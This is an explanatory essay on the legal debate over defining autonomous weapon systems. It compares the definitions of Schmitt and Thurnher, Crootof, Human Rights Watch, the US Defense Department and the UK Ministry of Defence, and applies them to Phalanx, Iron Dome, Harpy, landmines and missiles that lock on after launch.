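# Can autonomous weapons be defined apart from weapons already in use? The dispute among international law scholars

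## The definitions and weapons in dispute

By most definitions, an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can pick out a target and use force against it without a person ordering that particular attack. International lawyers have disagreed for more than a decade about which weapons fit this description. Some keep the term for machines that nobody has yet fielded, while others apply it to guns and missiles that armed forces have used since the Cold War. The disagreement matters because campaigners and many governments want a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons, and negotiators need to know which weapons it would cover.

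The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many warships carry as a last defence against missiles, is hard to classify. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) grouped it with defences that writers sometimes label "automatic", but they counted Aegis, the combat system that controls the weapons on many of the same ships, as "human-supervised". In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) proposed a definition under which a gun that selects and fires at its own targets is an autonomous weapon. If the Phalanx is automatic, a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover it. If it is human-supervised, whether the ban covers it would depend on whether the negotiators considered a watching operator to be enough control. If it is autonomous, every navy that joins the ban would have to remove it from its ships or negotiate an exception.

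Michael Schmitt chaired the International Law Department of the US Naval War College when the 2013 article came out. Jeffrey Thurnher, a lieutenant colonel in the US Army, taught in the same department as a military professor. They opposed a ban, partly because they believed no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage. Rebecca Crootof, a doctoral candidate in law at Yale and a fellow of its Information Society Project, replied that many states already had autonomous weapons in service. She doubted, however, that a complete ban could succeed, and she preferred regulation. All three wrote about the law of armed conflict, the international law on how war is fought, which many lawyers call international humanitarian law.

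### The call for a ban

The debate took its present form on 19 November 2012, when the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch (2012) released a report, written with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School, that called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. Human Rights Watch argued that such weapons could not meet the standards of the law of armed conflict, and that they would lack the human qualities that restrain soldiers from killing civilians even where the law fails to. It also argued that if a machine killed unlawfully, it would be hard to hold any person to account, which would weaken the law's power to deter further killings. As Crootof recounts, a coalition of non-governmental organisations formed in April 2013 solely to promote a ban, and by May 2014 more than eighty states had sent representatives to a meeting on the subject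 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

The scope of the ban that campaigners wanted depends on definitions near the front of Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*. The report defines a robot as a machine that can sense its surroundings and act on its programming. On this account all robots have some autonomy, so the presence of autonomy cannot distinguish the weapons to be banned. *Losing Humanity* instead sorts robotic weapons by the human's role in a decision loop, an idea taken from engineering. With a human "in the loop", the weapon selects a target and attacks only on a person's command. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and attacks by itself while an operator oversees it and can override it. With the human "out of the loop", it does both without human input.

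*Losing Humanity* counts as "fully autonomous" both out-of-the-loop weapons and weapons that nominally have a human on the loop, but with supervision so limited that they are effectively out of the loop. Schmitt and Thurnher mention only the first group in the footnote where they summarise the scheme. Human Rights Watch's wider definition is a sensible precaution against a state that puts an operator at a console merely to call the weapon supervised. But it also makes the boundary a matter of degree, since it does not specify how much time or information an operator needs for the supervision to be real. A ship's gun that gives its crew only a moment to object is close to that boundary, although the campaigners described their subject as future weapons.

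### The Pentagon's categories

Two days after the campaigners' report, Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. It is an internal policy on how the US armed forces develop and use weapons. Its glossary limits the definitions to the directive's own purposes, but legal writers borrowed them because they had no better ones.

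The Department defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". To select and engage means to pick out a target and use force against it, and most later definitions are based on those two functions. A human-supervised autonomous weapon system is designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, should engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. The system itself can still find and track possible targets, rank the chosen ones, time the shot and steer towards the target at the end of its flight, as long as a person decides what to attack.

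Schmitt and Thurnher matched these categories to the campaigners' loops:

| Position of the human | What the person does | US term |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Directs the weapon to select a target and attack it | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | Oversees a weapon that selects and attacks by itself | Human-supervised autonomous |
| Out of the loop | Nothing, once the weapon is active | "Fully autonomous" |

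The match is useful but loose, which causes problems later. The directive's glossary has no entry for a "fully autonomous" weapon. It includes human-supervised weapons in the broad class of autonomous weapon systems, whereas the loop vocabulary treats them as a separate category. The United States therefore has autonomous weapons according to the glossary, but not according to the bottom row of the table. The top row is also an imperfect match. A person in the loop commands the attack, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon in the American sense needs only a target that somebody chose beforehand, and it may strike long after anyone could call it back.

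The version in force in 2026 is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in effect since 25 January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that it revised the old policy without radically changing it, and the main definition supports that judgment. "Human operator" became "operator", and human-supervised weapons became operator-supervised ones. Two smaller edits to the meaning of target selection matter more for this dispute. The 2012 version defined it as the determination that a target "is to be engaged", which the 2023 version changed to the identification of a target for engagement. The new wording sounds less like a decision and more like something a radar or a seeker does.

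The other edit clarifies the phrase "specific target groups." The 2012 text allowed semi-autonomous weapons to attack such groups but did not define them. The 2023 glossary limits the phrase to a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes a general class, such as every tank of one model. Schmitt and Thurnher had described semi-autonomous weapons as attacking specific targets "or categories of targets" that an operator selects. A missile sent to hunt any tank of a given model is therefore semi-autonomous on their description but autonomous under the current directive.

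The categories determine how much review an American weapon gets. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" with every system. An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service, although the deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The Department of Defense's exemptions from the review include semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode and operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, so long as they target objects and not people. A ship's missile-defence gun fits the second exemption. None of these rules prohibits autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, points out that American officials and foreign leaders often cite a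 rule requiring a human in the loop, but that no such rule exists (Horowitz (2025), *Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive again within 90 days and to review it every year after that. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, this puts the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text was public by the end of November. The vocabulary has also spread to commercial contracts. Early in 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic after it refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress,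 still finds no agreed definition in international forums, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a legal commentary from July, says that people routinely conflate the directive's categories.

### Five weapons

Such definitions are easier to judge when applied to specific weapons. Five weapons that already existed when Schmitt, Thurnher and Crootof wrote illustrate most of the points in dispute.

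An anti-personnel landmine lies in or on the ground until someone sets it off by stepping on it or pulling a tripwire. Nobody chooses the victim, and a simple mine cannot tell a soldier from a child. Both versions of the directive exclude mines, so the American categories do not settle whether a mine "selects" the person who steps on it.

The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun with its own radar. Its crew sets parameters that include the speed and altitude of an incoming object. In automatic operation, the gun detects, tracks and shoots at any object that meets those parameters, because a missile skimming the sea leaves only seconds to react. On many ships the Phalanx works under Aegis, a system that links the ship's sensors, computers and weapons. Sailors monitor Aegis from consoles, where they can intervene.

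Iron Dome protects Israeli towns and bases from rockets. Its radar detects a rocket in flight, a computer works out where the rocket will land, and the battery fires an interceptor missile if the landing point lies in a protected area. Schmitt and Thurnher note that the system can operate automatically on programmed parameters, but they class it as human-supervised because an operator can intervene.

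The Harpy, also Israeli, is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead and destroys itself in the attack. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there, scans for radar signals, and dives into a transmitter whose signal matches a type stored in its memory. The crew chooses the kind of target and the search area, but no person picks the particular radar it hits. The Harpy is therefore autonomous under the wording of the 2023 directive, because choosing a general class of targets does not count as selection by the operator.

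Missiles that lock on after launch are harder to classify. With an ordinary "fire and forget" missile, the pilot identifies a target and the missile's seeker locks on to it before launch, after which the missile steers itself. A missile that locks on after launch is fired before its seeker has found a target. It flies to where the crew expects the target to be, switches the seeker on and homes in on what it finds there. The Department of Defense has classed such missiles as semi-autonomous since 2012, on the condition that crews follow tactics and procedures that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the targets they chose. The classification therefore depends as much on the crew's conduct as on the missile. If a crew fires the same missile carelessly into a crowded shipping lane, the missile may well select the target itself.

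### Unlawful weapons and unlawful use

The legal distinction between unlawful weapons and unlawful uses of weapons matters throughout the dispute. Some weapons are unlawful in themselves, so no army may use them, even against a legitimate target. Most weapons are lawful, but the law forbids using them in particular ways.

Under the general law, a weapon is unlawful in itself on two main grounds: nobody can direct it at a military target or limit its effects as the law requires, or it causes suffering beyond any military need. Biological weapons are unlawful on the first ground. An army might release a contagious disease over an enemy barracks, which is a lawful target, but however careful it was, it could not keep the infection from spreading to civilians in the next town. A rifle is lawful because a soldier can aim it at an enemy combatant, and it remains lawful even if a soldier commits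 a war crime by deliberately shooting a civilian with it.

States can also agree by treaty to give up a weapon that general law would let them use with care. Many did so with anti-personnel mines in the Ottawa Convention of 1997. The United States did not join, so a mine that one army has given up entirely may still be legal for another to use within limits.

Schmitt and Thurnher apply the distinction to autonomous weapons. They accept that some conceivable designs would be unlawful in themselves under existing customary law, which grows out of the practice of states, with or without a new treaty. Others, they argue, would be unlawful only when someone used them in breach of the rules on attacks. *Losing Humanity* argues more broadly that fully autonomous weapons as a class could not meet those rules. That claim would be hard to defend if the class included a gun that shoots down missiles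 over open sea, with no civilians for miles.

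## Schmitt and Thurnher on full autonomy as a future category

The claim that no autonomous weapon had left the drawing board began as an answer to campaigners. In February 2013, three months after the call for a ban, Schmitt (2013) replied to Human Rights Watch's report in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. In May he and Thurnher published "Out of the Loop", which grew partly out of that reply and keeps much of its wording. Crootof's article appeared two years later, so neither text was written in response to it. Both were written against a proposal to ban what Human Rights Watch itself had called "future weapons", and their categories make most sense when read as a reply to that organization.

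### Where they draw the line

Schmitt and Thurnher begin with the Pentagon's 2012 definition, which includes human-supervised weapons. From this they derive what they call the crux of *full* autonomy, the capability to "identify, target, and attack a person or object without human interface". They do not remark on the shift from autonomy to full autonomy. They add that a weapon can be fully autonomous even if an operator is able to take control, provided it can operate on its own. They also say that every such weapon still involves people, because somebody has to program it and decide to send it into a particular area.

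They then place weapons already in service, including the American Patriot missile-defence system, in other categories:

| Weapon | Their category | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, Patriot, Iron Dome | Human-supervised | A person monitors the weapon and can override it |
| Phalanx | "Automatic" defence | It is solely defensive and fixed |
| Fire-and-forget missile | Semi-autonomous | The pilot identifies the target |

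Schmitt and Thurnher's reason for excluding the missile is the only one that has much to do with the capability they treat as the crux of full autonomy. The Phalanx gun can still identify, target and attack incoming threats even if it fires purely in defence, and "fixed" is an odd description of a gun mounted on a moving ship. They even introduce the Phalanx as one of several "other autonomous systems" before calling it automatic, a label they took from Human Rights Watch.

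The human-supervised weapons, Aegis, Patriot and Iron Dome, are harder to distinguish from fully autonomous ones. Schmitt and Thurnher concede that the "only substantive distinction" is that a person with the power to override the supervised weapons carefully monitors what they do. This sentence is new in the May article; Schmitt had listed the same three weapons in February without it. If full autonomy is a capability, a weapon has it whether or not anyone is watching, and Schmitt and Thurnher have already accepted that an operator may keep the power to take over a fully autonomous weapon. The three supervised weapons would then be fully autonomous too.

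If full autonomy instead means that nobody is watching the weapon, it describes how the weapon is crewed rather than the weapon itself. Iron Dome can already run automatically, so a commander could make it fully autonomous by sending the operator away, without changing its design.

Schmitt and Thurnher's semi-autonomous category, which includes weapons sent against a whole class of targets, has a similar problem. They also predict that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons will attack only targets that meet predetermined criteria, inside an area that people have set. Both descriptions fit the radar-hunting Harpy, which neither article mentions.

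Schmitt and Thurnher's own footnotes contain some evidence against a clean line between autonomous weapons and those already in use. They base their statement that the United States fielded no fully autonomous weapons on talking points in which the Pentagon also denied any plans for lethal autonomous weapon systems "other than human-supervised systems" for local defence. By that wording, supervised weapons are a kind of lethal autonomous weapon. In one note, they add that the United States did field autonomous weapon systems that used non-lethal force, such as an air-launched decoy that jams enemy radar along a preprogrammed route. In another, they report that Israel had deployed an autonomous ground vehicle to patrol its borders. They do not say that this vehicle could open fire by itself, so it does not refute them. But their claim that fully autonomous weapons are still on the drawing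 board holds only for weapons that are both lethal and unsupervised, a narrower class than the one they describe as the crux of full autonomy.

### A line borrowed from the campaigners

The best defence of Schmitt and Thurnher is that they were isolating the weapons Human Rights Watch wanted banned. They say that the other categories have "lesser degrees of autonomy" and that the campaigners had not suggested banning them. A lawyer who answers a proposal may reasonably take its target as given. Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) likewise describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that "do not yet exist". On this reading, the drawing-board claim meant only that nobody had built the weapons the campaigners feared, and both sides agreed on that.

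This supports Schmitt and Thurnher's claim better than it supports their definition. They called definition the "starting point" of any discussion, but theirs covers more weapons than the campaigners wanted to ban. It also leaves out some that the campaigners did want to ban, because the original call for a ban included weapons with only nominal human supervision. Their phrase about a person who "carefully monitors" the weapon seems to exclude nominal supervision, but they don't say how careful the monitoring must be.

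They could also have said that the future weapon would be a different kind of machine. They expected it to have general artificial intelligence with "human-like cognitive abilities", to learn from its surroundings, and sometimes to attack in swarms of small, expendable craft. Aegis is plainly not such a machine. But they never made any of these features part of the definition, and their forecast is hard to reconcile with their doubt, later in the article, that autonomous weapons will be able to make the subjective judgments that the law requires in the foreseeable future.

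Schmitt and Thurnher give practical reasons why armies would want full autonomy. They cite an estimate that a single Predator drone needs at least 55 people to operate it. An enemy can also jam the link between aircraft and operator, and combat may become too fast for people to follow. These are reasons to remove the human from a system that already works, which makes a fully autonomous weapon look like an existing supervised weapon with the human supervision removed.

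### Why autonomy does not make a weapon unlawful

Their legal argument is stronger than their classification and largely independent of it. It concerns whether autonomous weapons are unlawful in themselves.

The rule against unnecessary suffering is easy to apply to autonomous weapons because it concerns what a weapon does to the person it hits, not who or what decided to fire. An autonomous aircraft carrying bombs whose fragments surgeons cannot easily find would be unlawful only because of the bombs. The rule against uncontrollable effects works in much the same way. If an autonomous cyber weapon used malware likely to spread into civilian networks and cause physical damage there, the malware would make it unlawful.

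The contested step concerns aim. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits attacks with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. The same rule binds the United States as customary law, although it never joined the treaty. Schmitt and Thurnher argue as follows:

1. A weapon breaks this rule only if, given its intended use, there are no circumstances in which an armed force could use it discriminately.
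2. Some battlefields contain no civilians or civilian property.
3. On such a battlefield, even a weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian endangers no civilian.
4. So the inability to distinguish does not make a weapon unlawful in itself, unless its users intend it for places where civilians are present.

The SCUD missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91 illustrate the first premise. They were inaccurate, but Iraq could have used them lawfully against troops in open desert. Some struck very large military installations without seriously endangering civilians. Firing them at cities was unlawful, even though the cities contained military targets, because the missiles could not reliably hit those targets.

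Their examples for the second and third premises are an attack on a tank formation in a remote desert and the use of autonomous weapons from warships on the high seas, far from shipping routes. The commander must be able to keep the weapon inside the empty area, through its limited range or its programming. Arguably there must also be a time limit, since few places stay empty of civilians permanently. If the commander sends the same weapon along a road that carries both military and civilian traffic, that use is unlawful, but the weapon itself remains lawful.

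Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of an autonomous anti-personnel weapon designed for cities, where civilians and fighters mix. Such a weapon is unlawful in itself unless its sensors and software are good enough to tell the two apart.

The phrase "given its intended use" makes the result of a weapon's legal review depend on the purpose the state declares for it. Without the phrase, the urban weapon would pass too, since an army could always take it to the desert. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that such reviews consider a weapon's intended use and not every possible misuse. A state could therefore get a crude weapon through review by describing it as a desert weapon. The safeguard against using it in a town would then be the law on attacks, applied by whichever commander had the weapon at the time.

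### How much depends on the future

This reasoning does not depend on a futuristic weapon. The desert and high-seas cases assume a machine that cannot tell military targets from civilian ones, and the SCUD was not an advanced weapon in 1991. The reasoning applies equally to a Phalanx firing over open water, and Crootof later based her own legal argument on weapons already in use.

Schmitt and Thurnher rely more on future technology when they discuss places where civilians are present. They note that sensors can already measure an object's shape, speed and material, and they expect software to use such readings to calculate the degree of doubt about a target. Proportionality, which makes an attack unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, is harder to automate. Armed forces already have a method for estimating the harm, and a machine could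 run it. But military advantage depends on the situation. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops, for example, is worth more than destroying one far behind the front.

Schmitt and Thurnher propose that people decide in advance how much civilian harm an attack could justify. A commander would set a limit for each kind of target. They suggest that a limit of one civilian for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. More advanced software might raise the limit when it found tanks massed together. They acknowledge that nobody had developed algorithms to assess military advantage, so this part of their argument was a forecast.

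Schmitt and Thurnher also say that humans are never really "out of the loop", since people choose the settings and order the launch. This is a sound point about responsibility, but it makes fully autonomous weapons look even more like weapons already in service, whose crews also set parameters and switch them on. They concede that the longer a weapon operates after its last human programming, the more likely it is to do something its commander did not foresee. Human Rights Watch raised this objection in 2014, arguing that deciding to deploy a weapon is not the same as deciding to attack, and that nobody can guarantee at launch that a later strike will be proportionate.

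The argument that a ban would be premature depends almost entirely on fully autonomous weapons not having been fielded yet. Schmitt reasoned that nobody could know the drawbacks or benefits of such a weapon before it was in use. If it turned out to spare civilians, as it might, a ban would leave commanders with lawful weapons that did more harm. He found only one recent precedent for banning a weapon before anyone fielded it, the 1995 prohibition of permanently blinding lasers, and thought that states had given up very little by accepting it because lasers that blind temporarily can generally do the same job.

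He overstated the point when he called it premature to draw conclusions even about legality, having just concluded that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves. The two statements are compatible if the first concerns particular designs and the second concerns autonomy in general. The larger difficulty is distinguishing fully autonomous weapons from those already in use. If Aegis and Iron Dome differ from fully autonomous weapons only in having a supervisor, their service records are evidence of how such weapons behave, and ignorance is a reason to postpone conclusions only about more advanced designs.

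Human supervision is not an obvious reason to set that evidence aside. Both articles use the 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner to show that having a human in the loop does not prevent every mistake. The crew of the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser equipped with Aegis, shot down the airliner because they believed it was descending to attack them, while the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. The case also suggests that, contrary to what people assume, a weapon's record may not be better with a supervisor than without one.

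### Human Rights Watch's replies

In 2014 Human Rights Watch answered Schmitt's remark that not every battlefield contains civilians by arguing that one can almost always imagine a lawful use for a widely condemned weapon. Defenders of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, had often said that an army could lawfully drop them on a military target in an empty desert, but armies then used them widely in populated areas. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) adds the examples of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. It concludes that lawful uses in narrow circumstances should not legitimise a whole class of weapons.

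Schmitt and Thurnher argued that existing law does not already prohibit autonomous weapons as a class. The cluster munitions record does not rebut that argument, but it does give states a reason to add a prohibition by treaty, as they did for cluster munitions in 2008. Both sides could therefore be right. The campaigners still maintained that fully autonomous weapons would probably never comply *reliably* with the rules on attacks, and a few lawful uses in the desert do not contradict that.

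Human Rights Watch's reply is stronger on policy. Schmitt and Thurnher had relied heavily on the duty to take precautions, under which an attacker may not use an autonomous weapon if another available weapon would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians and no significant added risk to its operator. Human Rights Watch objected that this protects civilians only from attackers who obey the law, and that even forces which usually obey it might be tempted to break it in desperate circumstances. Programmed boundaries have the same weakness, because they confine a weapon to the desert only if the commander sets them there.

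In 2016 Human Rights Watch also responded to the objection that a ban would be premature. It argued that states are reluctant to give up a weapon once they have invested heavily in it and their rivals have it, so waiting for evidence could mean waiting too long. It borrowed the precautionary principle from environmental law, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for inaction when the possible damage is serious or irreversible. Its model was the ban on blinding lasers, which Schmitt had treated as a minor exception. It also argued that negotiators could leave the exact wording of a definition until the end, as they had in the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers.

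That postpones the problem with existing weapons but does not remove it. Human Rights Watch lists intercepting rockets among the hypothetical lawful uses that critics had proposed for fully autonomous weapons, but Iron Dome was already doing this in 2012. Elsewhere it suggests leaving missile defence to "automatic" systems, which carry out a preprogrammed sequence in a more structured environment. It also places automation and autonomy on a single spectrum. Like the lawyers they were answering, the campaigners needed to keep missile defences out of the class of fully autonomous weapons, and they relied on a difference of degree to do so.

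## Crootof's definition and the weapons it covers

Crootof doubted that negotiators could build a treaty on a difference of degree. She wondered why people who accept an "automatic" gun that identifies, tracks and attacks an incoming threat should object to an "autonomous" weapon that would do the same to a target. Gubrud (2015), a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, pointed out that "lethal autonomous weapon systems" still had no official definition when states held their second meeting on them in Geneva in April 2015.

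Crootof meant her definition only to sort weapons by what a person must do before the weapon uses lethal force against a specific target. She accepted that other fields need other definitions. Engineers, for instance, rate a robot by how often it needs contact with its operator, how well it copes with uncertainty and how freely it changes its plan to finish a task. A weapon can score high on one of these scales and low on another. Crootof thought such gradations useful in research but too fine for a treaty, because they could make one weapon legal and another illegal even though the two behave alike in battle.

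### Her quarrel with earlier definitions

Crootof argued that some definitions set the bar for autonomy too low. Asaro's *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) counted any automated system as autonomous if it could start using lethal force without a human's "specific, conscious, and deliberate decision". Gubrud called a system autonomous if it operated "without further human intervention". Crootof objected that under such definitions a crude landmine is as autonomous as Hal 9000, the scheming computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

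Asaro, a philosopher of technology, had anticipated this problem. He named mines, some guided missiles and some automatic defences as precursors of the weapons that worried him. He wanted a treaty to establish the principle that nobody may take a human life without an informed and considered human decision in each use of force. The treaty would prohibit killing without such a decision, whatever the weapon. Crootof's complaint is therefore fair if his wording is read as a list of weapons to ban, but he meant it mainly to state that principle.

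The British definition had the opposite fault. In a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, the UK Ministry of Defence (2011) reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", which would "in effect, be self-aware". It called a machine "automated" if it followed rules without human-level understanding of its situation, however complex the rules. The ministry accepted that nobody could yet build an autonomous system in this sense. Crootof concluded that the British policy against using autonomous weapons had almost no practical effect.

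The UK Ministry of Defence also used its own terms inconsistently. It called both the Phalanx and C-RAM, a related land-based system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, "fully automated", but a few pages later it gave C-RAM as an example of an autonomous weapon system. The ministry's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, which replaced the note in 2017, kept the test of higher-level intent and stated that fully autonomous weapons did not exist. *Shifting definitions* (2018), a briefing from the British campaign group Article 36, found "some welcome flexibility" and attributed it to pressure from campaigners and members of parliament.

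By April 2023 the ministry had withdrawn the 2017 doctrine. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, urged a parliamentary inquiry to bring the British definition closer to the American one. He also noted that the ministry, in its air power doctrine updated in November 2022, still denied that the United Kingdom had any armed autonomous aircraft. That denial is hard to assess without knowing which definition the ministry now uses.

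Crootof thought other definitions distinguished autonomous weapons from automatic ones in the wrong way. The roboticist Noel Sharkey called a robot automatic if it carries out a preprogrammed sequence in a structured environment, and autonomous if it uses its sensors to adjust to an open one. Human Rights Watch had relied on this distinction when it called existing missile defences automatic. Under Sharkey's definitions, the same gun could be automatic in one location and autonomous in another. Crootof asked what a "structured" environment could mean in war, and she thought nobody could enforce a ban that depended on a weapon's location.

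Crootof considered the Pentagon's 2012 definition the best available because it depended on what a weapon can do. But she objected to the Pentagon's separate semi-autonomous category. Missiles that lock on after launch fall into that category because their crews are supposed to limit what the seeker can find. Crootof replied that every autonomous weapon will operate within limits that people have set, because no commander will just tell a machine to "eliminate the enemy". If setting limits counts as selecting a target, hardly any weapon is autonomous. Gubrud, whom she quotes, called the category "a loophole The Terminator could walk through", because the Pentagon did not restrict how sophisticated the missile could be.

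A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* points out that armed forces have used radar-seeking missiles of this kind since the 1980s, and that such a missile will destroy the radar it finds even if that radar is on the roof of a school. Crootof acknowledges the contrary view that these missiles hit only targets a person has already chosen. That view is plausible when there is only one radar for the missile to find, but much less so when there are several.

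### The definition, clause by clause

Crootof defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon system that "is capable of independently selecting and engaging targets" and does so "based on conclusions derived from gathered information and preprogrammed constraints".

"Weapon system" is a broad term that includes software and weapons that do not kill. Crootof's example of software is Stuxnet, the computer worm that apparently attacked the machines controlling Iran's uranium centrifuges. She treats it as a weapon, though not necessarily an autonomous one.

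The phrase about conclusions separates autonomous weapons from automated ones. A simple landmine is automated because it only reacts to its trigger. Crootof imagines a mine that would be autonomous because it runs the pressure reading through an algorithm to judge whether a child or a tank caused it, then explodes or stays inert. The phrase "preprogrammed constraints" makes clear that the weapon doesn't need free will. Its program may contain anything from the law of armed conflict to the boundaries of a single mission, and even a weapon that learns in the field can learn only what its program allows. Crootof disagrees here with the British ministry, which classed machines that follow rules as merely automated.

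Crootof replaced the Pentagon's "can", which she thought lawyers kept misreading, with the stronger "is capable of". The Aegis system on warships has four modes. In "semiautomatic" mode, an operator controls the decisions to use lethal force. "Casualty" mode is based on the assumption that the operators are incapacitated, so the system may fire in defence without them. By Crootof's definition, a ship with Aegis carries an autonomous weapon even if its navy never uses casualty mode.

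Crootof explains independent selection with the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. In SPOT mode, a person puts the robot on a dirty patch and it cleans in a spiral from there. In CLEAN mode, the robot estimates the size of the room and decides where to go. It steers itself in both modes, but a person chooses the "target" only in SPOT mode. A semi-autonomous weapon is like a Roomba that only has SPOT mode. However much it does by itself, a person must take some affirmative step, such as picking the target or ordering the weapon to fire. An autonomous weapon can find its own targets from a general description.

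The same comparison explains her view of supervision. An owner who runs the Roomba only in SPOT mode, or watches it closely in CLEAN mode, still owns a robot that can clean a room by itself. Crootof thought supervision of a weapon might be crucial for regulations and for deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong, but she did not use it to decide whether a weapon is autonomous. She therefore rejected the separate category of "fully" autonomous weapons. For similar reasons, she ignored whether a weapon targets people or objects and whether it is for attack or defence.

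This gives her four classes. Inert weapons, such as rocks, swords and pistols, need a person to operate them at the moment of use. Automated weapons, such as landmines and tripwire guns, respond to a trigger according to fixed rules. Semi-autonomous weapons include remotely operated drones and guided munitions sent against a target a person has already chosen. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets by themselves.

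### Five weapons under four definitions

In the table below, "inferred" marks a classification that follows from a definition but that its authors did not state. The American entries use the 2023 wording.

| Weapon | US directive | UK, 2011 | Schmitt and Thurnher | Crootof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple landmine | Excluded | Automated (inferred) | Not fully autonomous (inferred) | Automated |
| Phalanx | Supervised autonomous (inferred) | Fully automated | "Automatic" defence | Autonomous |
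| Iron Dome | Supervised autonomous if it can fire without approval, otherwise semi-autonomous (inferred) | Automated (inferred) | Human-supervised | Semi-autonomous in her discussion, autonomous in her chart |
| Harpy | Autonomous (inferred) | Automated (inferred) | Semi-autonomous (inferred) | Autonomous |
| Missile seeking a general type of target | Autonomous (inferred) | Automated (inferred) | Semi-autonomous (inferred) | Autonomous |

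The British definition puts all these weapons in one class, so it is useless for telling them apart. Crootof's definition classifies them much as the American one does. Schmitt and Thurnher also began from the American definition, so the three lawyers' starting points were closer than their conclusions suggest.

Crootof disagrees with Schmitt and Thurnher on two separate questions. The first, raised by the Phalanx and Iron Dome, is whether a weapon's defensive role or supervision by an operator should affect its classification. The second, raised by the Harpy and the target-seeking missile, is whether a person who picks a category of target has selected the target. Schmitt and Thurnher's wording implies that the person has, while Crootof thinks the choice must be more specific. A treaty drafter could agree with Crootof that a supervised gun is autonomous and with Schmitt and Thurnher that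 a missile sent against enemy tanks is not.

### The landmine that thinks

Crootof concedes that critics could, "with some justification," call the line between automated and autonomous weapons arbitrary. A mine that explodes when someone steps on it and a mine that first evaluates the weight both work without further human help. She admits that this difficulty might be a reason to drop the clause about conclusions from her definition, but she keeps it because she thinks having at least a minimal capacity for independent analysis is a relevant difference.

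This problem is more serious than Crootof acknowledges. An ordinary anti-tank mine with a stiff pressure plate will usually explode under a tank but not under a child. It does mechanically much of what her thinking mine does with an algorithm. Crootof says elsewhere that a legal definition should not separate weapons that operate similarly in practice, and by that standard the two mines belong in the same category.

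Her four classes have the same problem. She ranks them from least to most autonomous, with automated weapons such as landmines below semi-autonomous ones such as remotely operated drones. But a landmine kills without an operator, while the drone needs someone to order the strike. If the legal concern is how much a person must do before the weapon uses force, the mine should rank above the drone. It ranks lower only because it processes less information, which is a measure of complexity, the kind of engineering standard she set out to avoid.

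The encapsulated torpedo mine, which is on her list of autonomous systems, falls near this line. She says Russia and China use the weapon, which waits on the seabed until a passing ship activates it and then releases a torpedo that attacks a target. She calls it autonomous partly because whoever lays it does not know what it will hit, but that is true of any mine. The torpedo's ability to seek out a target after release could distinguish this mine from others, but she does not explain what conclusions the torpedo draws.

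Removing the clause would make the definition more consistent, but simple mines would then count as autonomous weapons. Crootof's definition would have much the same breadth that she criticised in Asaro's and Gubrud's.

### Iron Dome and the "sufficient time" test

Crootof classifies Iron Dome as semi-autonomous in one place and autonomous in another. She first describes a battery that identifies an incoming rocket, recommends a response and waits for an operator, who has seconds to decide whether to order it to fire. Because that order is an affirmative action, she classes Iron Dome as semi-autonomous, along with C-RAM. She classes the Phalanx under Aegis as autonomous because it fires unless its crew stops it. But her chart of the four classes lists C-RAM and Iron Dome with the Phalanx as autonomous weapons.

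Crootof considers whether to count a human command when the operator has only seconds to give it. She sees three advantages in counting it: the line would be clear, armies hoping to escape a ban would have a reason to build in a human command, and it would be easier to trace responsibility for each shot. But an operator under such pressure may simply approve what the computer recommends. People tend to trust a machine's judgment over their own, and studies show that their attention declines as they monitor more systems. Crootof thinks it unfair to blame operators for a decision that the machine had in effect already made.

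She therefore adds the condition that a weapon counts as effectively autonomous unless the operator has "sufficient time" to evaluate what the target is, how much it matters militarily and what incidental harm the attack is likely to cause. If a few seconds is not enough time for that, Iron Dome is autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, which is consistent with the chart.

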